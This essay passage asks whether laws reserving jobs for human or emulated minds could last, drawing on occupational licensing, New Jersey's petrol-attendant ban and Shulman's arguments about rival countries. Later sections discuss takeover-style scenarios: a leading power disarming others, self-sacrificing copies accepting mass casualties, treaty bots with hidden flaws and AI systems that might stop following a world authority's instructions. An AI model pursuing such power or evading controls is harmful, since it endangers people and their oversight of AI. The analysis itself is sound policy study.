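A law could keep the emulated auditor in her post long after depositors stop caring who audits their bank. Suppose only a human mind may sign a bank's accounts, and she costs $16 million a year more than an engineered auditor. If the bank has ten million customers and passes the cost on, each pays an extra $1.60 a year. Few will notice, and hardly anyone will campaign for repeal. The companies that supply emulated auditors would lose their whole market if the law were repealed, so they would spend heavily to keep it.

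People in a protected job also tend to influence the rules that govern it. Members of a licensed profession usually sit on the board that decides who may join, and legislators ask their advice because they know the work. So even after the original reason for a rule has disappeared, everyone with much at stake may still want to keep it.

### How long have protected jobs lasted?

About 5% of American workers needed a licence to do their job in the early 1950s, and almost 22% did in 2019, according to Plemmons and Timmons (2021), in *Occupational Licensing*. States have very rarely dropped a licensing requirement. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched forty years of state records and found only eight cases. They attribute this to lobbying by professional associations and the cost of official reviews. Removing a union is far more common,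 and workers filed over 700 petitions a year to remove one between 2001 and 2010.

Some of the occupations that lost their licences had few members left to defend them. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. Alabama dropped its licence for barbers in 1983 and brought it back thirty years later.

Repeal has since become more common. Kukaev, Thornton and Timmons (2021), in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States*, count 35 cases in the five years after the first study, more than half of them in Rhode Island. Many were minor. Rhode Island stopped licensing people who clean the pipes between beer kegs and taps, and Idaho abolished a licence for cemetery historians that it had never issued. None of the 35 involved doctors or lawyers.

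Most of these licences protect people from competition by other people rather than by machines. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found that only one, lift operator, disappeared mainly because of automation. Automatic lifts existed from 1900, but the public took about five decades to get comfortable with them, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Bessen also mentions a 2013 study that judged 37 occupations, including accountants and auditors, fully automatable with the technology of the day. Three years later, machines had not completely taken over any of them.

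Law explains little of why jobs have survived automation. In Bessen's account, they survived because machines usually took over only some of the tasks. In the nineteenth century, machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought more of it. Cheaper audits would not protect human auditors' jobs in this way if engineered AI could do the whole job.

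Pumping petrol in New Jersey is a better example of a job that survives by law. The state banned self-service in 1949, when pumps were harder and riskier to use. West Virginia University's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) reports that large stations asked for the ban to stop a small rival from undercutting them, but a pollster quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) says small owners wanted protection from very large stations. In both accounts, owners wanted to keep competitors out, but the ban now also protects about 7,000 attendants. Oregon, the only other state with a ban, fully repealed it in 2023.

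New Jersey's ban on self-service gas adds an estimated 4.4 cents to the price of a gallon. A driver who buys 500 gallons a year pays an extra $22, while a full-time attendant on $16 an hour earns about $32,000. The ban benefits a small group at other people's expense, but most of the people paying approve of it. In June 2026, 64% of New Jersey voters supported the rule and 24% opposed it, almost the same as in 2012, according to FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026). Politicians have also been wary of changing it. A 2006 bill for a one-year trial of self-service died without a hearing, and in 2022 the governor called the issue "sort of a political third rail", as Transport Topics' *New Jersey Drivers Still Don’t Want to Pump Their Own Gas* reports. Depositors might likewise become attached to having a human mind sign their bank's accounts.

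The rule that airliners must carry at least two pilots is less clearly a privilege, because the safety argument for it is still serious. Unions are defending it against automation. The International Transport Workers' Federation has brought cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers into the pilots' campaign (*Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*), and warns them that their own jobs could be next (*Safety Starts With 2*).

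In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration tightened a similar rule for smaller aircraft by ending a 40-year exemption that let a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The change affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency's reasons were safety and widespread disregard of the exemption's conditions (Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*), so the decision is not evidence that unions can win such protection.

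All these rules affect small parts of slowly growing economies. If all 7,000 attendants worked full time, their wages would come to about $224 million a year, or roughly 0.03% of New Jersey's output. In an economy that doubles about every 25 years, even a larger waste would take generations to add up. New Jersey also faces no threat of conquest by a neighbour with cheaper petrol, because both belong to the same federation.

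### Who would defend the emulations' privilege?

Early emulations would need so much computing power that there would be too few of them to protect their jobs by voting. The companies that owned them would have to do most of the lobbying, as petrol station owners once did.

If emulations became as cheap as Hanson expects, there could be many of them, and copies of one person would be unusually easy to organise because they would want much the same things. Bostrom and Shulman point out that easier coordination within small groups can weaken coordination across society, as when companies form a cartel and then obstruct the regulator. They suggest that campaign finance laws may need revision because those laws assume people coordinate poorly. They also note that a group of selfless copies spread across several countries might survive action by any one government.

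Emulations as a whole might be less united. Most would not hold a reserved post, so an emulated help-line worker would pay the higher bank charges like everyone else. Emulations of rival auditors would compete for the same jobs. All emulations would benefit if the law counted them as human, but only some would benefit from keeping engineered AI out of auditing.

Living people would already have the votes and most of the posts, and they might prefer to keep both kinds of software out. Past disputes over licensing give some idea of when they would. Cosmetologists in Alabama supported a licence for barbers, but Virginia's medical society fought one for naturopaths. Thornton and Timmons suggest that two occupations can both gain from licensing when customers see them as near substitutes. When customers can easily tell them apart, the established occupation does better if the newcomer has no licence,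 because a licence would raise its standing. Living auditors would probably be in the doctors' position at first, since their strongest selling point against an emulation would be that they are indisputably human.

The most likely early rule therefore reserves posts for biological humans. Emulations might become eligible later because some people already in office want to be emulated themselves. For example, a 70-year-old member of the licensing board who planned to have her brain scanned would have a personal reason to let emulations keep their licences.

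### Shulman's argument from rival countries

A privilege that is secure at home can still fail if other countries do without it. Shulman argues this about a different rule, one that restrains emulations willing to be copied and deleted for a shared cause. In his example, such emulations are the cheap competitors that some countries keep out. Here engineered AI is the cheap competitor and emulations have the protection, but the same reasoning applies:

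1. Protection is costly.
2. The economy grows very fast, doubling perhaps every few weeks.
3. Countries with less regulation pull far ahead.
4. The other countries repeal their rules, or the leaders overpower them.

An invented example shows how these steps fit together. Two countries start with economies of equal size. The open country lets engineered AI do any job. The protected country reserves some jobs for human minds, so its economy takes longer to double by a fraction *d*. After the open economy has doubled *n* times, the protected country's share of their combined output is

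share = 1 / (1 + 2^(*nd*/(1 + *d*)))

| Doubling time of the open economy | Extra time the protected economy needs | Protected share after one year | Protected share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5% | 40% | 12% |
| One month | 1% | 48% | 40% |
| One month | 0.1% | 49.8% | 49% |
| One year | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| 25 years | 5% | 49.97% | 49.8% |

If economies double every month, a 5% delay reduces the protected country from an equal to a minor power in five years, but at roughly today's growth rates the same delay barely matters over that period.

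A rule that reserves a few top offices for emulations costs little in wages. A thousand emulated officials running around the clock at $40,000 an hour each would cost $350 billion a year, or about 1% of present US output. If the economy doubled every month while their number and price stayed the same, the cost would fall to about 0.0003% of output within a year. But a rule that a human mind must approve every loan would cost more as the number of loans grew.

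Waiting for human decisions could set a country back much more than paying human wages. If each doubling had to wait 36 hours, about 5% of a month, for an official to approve the next set of power stations, the delay would be enough to produce the decline in the first row of the table. An emulation working at five times human speed could decide in about seven hours. That would cut the delay to 1% of a month, and the protected country would have 40% of output after five years instead of 12%. A country that insisted on human minds in such posts would therefore have a strong reason to admit emulations as well as living people.

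Top officials could also slow growth by making poor decisions. The taxes a finance minister sets affect the economy far more than her salary does. An official who just approved whatever an engineered system recommended would cause neither long delays nor bad policy, so competition would put the least pressure on posts that carry only formal power.

No national economy has come close to doubling every month. China's took about seven years to double at its fastest. Shulman's figure comes from economic models, including Hanson's, in which software can replace human labour and owners can copy it freely. Emulations would meet both conditions, and so would sufficiently capable engineered AI. But mines, factories and power stations take time to build however many minds plan them, and the slowest to build could hold back the rest of the economy. Doubling once a year would still be extraordinary,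 but at that rate the protected country would keep 46% of output after five years.

**Would less regulated countries pull far ahead?** The calculation leaves out trade and investment. If the protected country's citizens owned shares in the open country's companies, their incomes could grow faster than their own economy. The calculation also assumes the rule has no benefits. If human officials prevented disasters, the protected country might keep up. Suppose the rule makes each doubling of output take 5% longer. The two economies would then grow equally fast on average if, once every 21 doublings, the open one suffered a crisis that halved its output. That is every 21 months if output doubles monthly, or every 525 years if it doubles every 25 years. In a fast economy, human officials would therefore have to prevent disasters very often to make up for the delay.

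An early lead could also give a country access to resources that other countries never reach. Bostrom and Shulman expect unclaimed resources, especially in outer space, to become much more important, and a society that could use them might soon grow far larger than one that couldn't.

Outside pressure might lead a country to repeal laws that favour emulations. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of how long institutions could last with advanced AI, gives two historical examples of such pressure. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. In the Soviet Union, by one account, party members lost faith in their own system when they saw richer and happier societies abroad. An emulated minister might likewise support repeal once she saw her country falling behind, even if it meant losing her job.

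A country with 12% of output might keep its independence, because nuclear weapons can protect a small state from a large one. But Shulman thinks a big enough technological lead could let the leader disarm everyone else. He also imagines a war in which retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would consider that a catastrophe, but self-sacrificing copies could consider it no worse than routine deletion, because new copies could soon replace the dead. A government run by engineered AI might be as careless about losing its software, but it could not replace its living citizens. Bostrom and Shulman think an early attack is less likely than a race to outgrow rivals, after which the winner could easily coerce the others.

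Shulman's argument is therefore strong against a rule that slows a whole economy during very fast growth, but much weaker against a rule that covers only a few top offices, provided the officials decide quickly and reasonably well.

### Treaties and dominant states

Countries could protect emulations' jobs more safely if they all adopted the same rule, but each would then be tempted to cheat. If economies doubled every month and the rule made each doubling take 5% longer, a country that secretly dropped the rule for a year would end up with an economy nearly 50% larger than that of a partner that kept it. If inspectors caught the country within a month, it would have gained only about 3%.

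This kind of cheating might be difficult to catch because it would leave few traces. A hidden weapons factory can be photographed, but a minister who approves everything an AI recommends looks on paper like one who makes her own decisions. Shulman's joint inspection teams would have to examine how officials reached their decisions as well as who signed them.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties build to enforce an agreement. Two countries that distrust each other could build one together, but one might hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Alternatively, the less advanced country could build the bot, if it is able to, and the more advanced one could inspect it. If they used an emulation instead, neither side would have designed her mind, but each would still have to trust the scan and the software that ran her, and she might have loyalties of her own.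 Bostrom and Shulman also warn that AI may help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them.

A dominant country could keep the rule for a while on its own. Suppose its rivals doubled their output every month, while it took 5% longer to double its own. If it began with 90% of world output, it would still have 55% after five years and would fall below half about seven months later. To keep the privilege for longer, it would have to use its power to impose the rule on its rivals or stop them from overtaking it.

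### A single world authority

Shulman makes an exception for a world order strong enough to control competition, which Bostrom calls a "singleton". He thinks emulations would probably try to create one if they could, because unrestrained competition might force them to accept changes that made them less sane or less human. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that Shulman has shown at most that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's, which is far from a world government.

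If such an authority existed, it could keep an inefficient rule for a very long time, because the rule would make the world poorer without helping any rival. Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with uncontested economic and military power could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and they leave open whether anyone will create such an institution. They are fairly confident that it could preserve its instructions exactly and defend itself, but less sure that its AI systems would keep following those instructions.

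They expect disagreement between powerful actors to be a bigger obstacle than cost. But the actors could begin with an institution likely to last a few decades, then make it more durable as they became surer of what they wanted. The institution could also leave some matters open to change, for example by democratic vote.

Emulations could have a special role in interpreting laws, because no written rule can cover every case. If a constitution requires a human mind to control each bank, someone may have to decide a thousand years later whether an emulation with an artificial memory still counts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds and consulting them on such questions. For a new or important decision, the institution would start an emulation from her original saved state, before centuries of experience could change her values, and teach her only what she needed to judge the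 case.

An emulation's answer could depend on what she was taught, so the institution could start several copies, brief them differently and let them discuss the question. Other copies could advise on the briefings. Routine work would go to AI systems designed to do whatever this slower process would recommend. The emulations would resemble a constitutional court that met only for hard cases. This arrangement would cost a tiny fraction as much as putting a human mind in every post.

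Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the same arrangement would work with engineered minds. They also suspect that engineered AI could eventually carry out instructions more reliably, because most humans have other desires, such as survival and status. Emulations would have the clearest advantage if the instruction was to do what a particular group of people would have wanted, since the institution could ask faithful copies of those people. There would be less reason to prefer emulations for an instruction such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons.

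Freedom from ageing would not by itself keep emulated rulers in office. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Rebellions and foreign invasions would still remove many dictators, so an emulated ruler who wanted to stay in power for centuries would also need to control her rivals.
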